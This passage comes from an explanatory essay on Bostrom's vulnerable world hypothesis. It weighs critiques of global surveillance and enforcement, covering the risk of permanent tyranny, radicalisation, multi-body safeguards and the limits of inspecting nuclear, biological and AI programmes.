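Bostrom doubts that governments would cooperate in time without such an authority. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. They still spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

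He says the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against them outweigh it. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to try anything better.

Bostrom's proposals all depend on modern technology. The tags would need chip factories, mobile networks, data centres and a reliable electricity supply. A strict worldwide restriction might therefore leave people with fertiliser, hospitals and most of their machines, but without privacy or the power to change their government. Bostrom also thinks that enough policing and governance would usually make further invention safe. In that case people could be safe without giving up modern life, though they might have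 to give up political freedom.

### Could the enforcers be the greater danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who defends rapid technological progress, argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. States have come closer than anyone else to killing on the scale Bostrom has in mind. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and it would find a stagnant society easier to control than a growing one. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI, which are among the technologies it was supposed to guard against.

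He adds that a government that can solve a problem may not want to. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world government would have similar interest groups to please, and voters would find it even harder to supervise.

These are strong arguments against giving a world state unlimited power, but they don't show that doing so would raise the total risk. Whether it would depends on how dangerous the technology is. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, even a cruel government might save more people than it killed. Tabarrok proposes instead that we develop technology broadly and quickly, so that defences appear sooner. If progress went twice as fast, a defence that was ten years away would arrive in five. But this assumes that a defence is possible and that people survive until it arrives.

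One commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of surveillance and never claimed to have a remedy for everything. Tabarrok accepted that some of his wording was careless, but still thought the narrower claim was wrong. He also sees a good case for modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies, so he and Bostrom disagree more about world government than about inspectors.

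The economist Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, worries about a tyranny that never ends. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, he gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledges that this is a guess. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. For a regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand, its chance of falling would have to stay below about 0.07 per cent a year.

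Caplan argued earlier, on Econlib (2005), that past tyrannies had a weakness that a world government would not have. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall behind, and what those leaders see may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. It would also have no foreign enemies to drive it from power, as Vietnam's army did to the Khmer Rouge in 1979.

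A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats it as a global problem in its own right. People who care about the long-term future therefore can't treat enforcement as the safe choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a world authority would cut the risk of extinction from 16 to 5 per cent but add 15 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. The authority would be worth having only if such a tyranny were less than about three-quarters as bad as extinction.

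In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković points out that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed. The title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears that heavy surveillance could radicalise people in the same way and so create more of the attackers it was meant to stop. He calls his points additions to Bostrom's proposals rather than criticisms of them.

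A novel isn't evidence of how often surveillance radicalises people. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters from 8,300 to 16,600 but caught 99 per cent of them, 166 would get through, compared with the 8,300 who would be free to act without it. Radicalisation is a much stronger objection when there are very few plotters to begin with, or when the danger turns out not to exist.

Ćirković would also have researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He compares this knowledge to a mechanic's understanding of how the parts of a car fit together. The map would make narrow restrictions easier to design, but a good one would also be useful to an attacker, so somebody would have to keep parts of it secret.

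### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could stop catastrophes and still leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls this kind of surveillance "provably beneficial". By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible, and practical safeguards elsewhere.

He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know. Apple knows far more about him, he writes, than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Most surveillance agencies have also had little outside oversight and no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means nobody has seriously tried some obvious improvements.

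The comparison with Apple offers limited reassurance, because Apple can't imprison its customers and they can buy another phone. Nielsen also argues that surveillance tends towards monopoly, so it's unclear where the competition would come from. He hasn't worked out a design, and he leaves open what would count as beneficial. Someone would have to settle that before anyone could prove that a system achieved it.

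One possible safeguard Bostrom mentions is to require permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control and a 2 per cent chance of refusing a genuine emergency request.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a tyrant controls enough of them | Chance that they block a genuine request |
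|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Any three | About 1 in 120 | About 1 in 13,000 |

If all five have to agree, abuse is very unlikely, but any one of them can block an urgent search. Requiring only three prevents this but makes abuse much easier. The figures are also valid only if the five bodies are independent, and a tyrant who had taken over one would probably try to take over the rest.

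### What inspectors can find

Existing inspections are far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon, and they work best on things that are scarce and easy to measure. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Nielsen retells how the weapons designer Ted Taylor alarmed the writer John McPhee by explaining that, apart from the plutonium, a crude bomb needed little that was hard to get. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' records against its inspectors' measurements, puts seals and cameras on stores of these materials, and tests dust for particles that shouldn't be there.

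Iraq hid a weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1980s. In 1992 the agency's inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but they had no power to make the country stop its weapons programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

A cheap method for building viruses would leave few traces. The genetic sequence is a computer file, and the equipment is much the same as in an ordinary vaccine laboratory. Bostrom notes that the United States already vets people who handle dangerous germs, but that these controls still focus on samples, although information is increasingly the greater worry. A criminal can also move to a country with weaker rules.

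Inspectors can visit every uranium enrichment plant, but there are too many biology laboratories to do the same. If a country had 1,000 suitable laboratories and one was secretly making a weapon, inspectors who visited 50 at random each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting that laboratory within ten years, and even then they might not recognise what they saw.

AI falls in between. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity used to train a very powerful system. But the finished system is a file that someone could copy in secret, though running it still takes computing power.

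For biology, Bostrom suggests starting with modest measures, such as tracking important equipment, checking customers and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because, as in the unilateralist's curse, the more people are involved, the more likely it is that at least one will act alone. If a secret project employed 100 people and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that somebody did. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands and stayed secret for years, so frightened employees must be much less likely to talk than that. A person working alone has no colleagues to report him, which is why Bostrom thinks the worst type 1 dangers might require constant surveillance of everyone.
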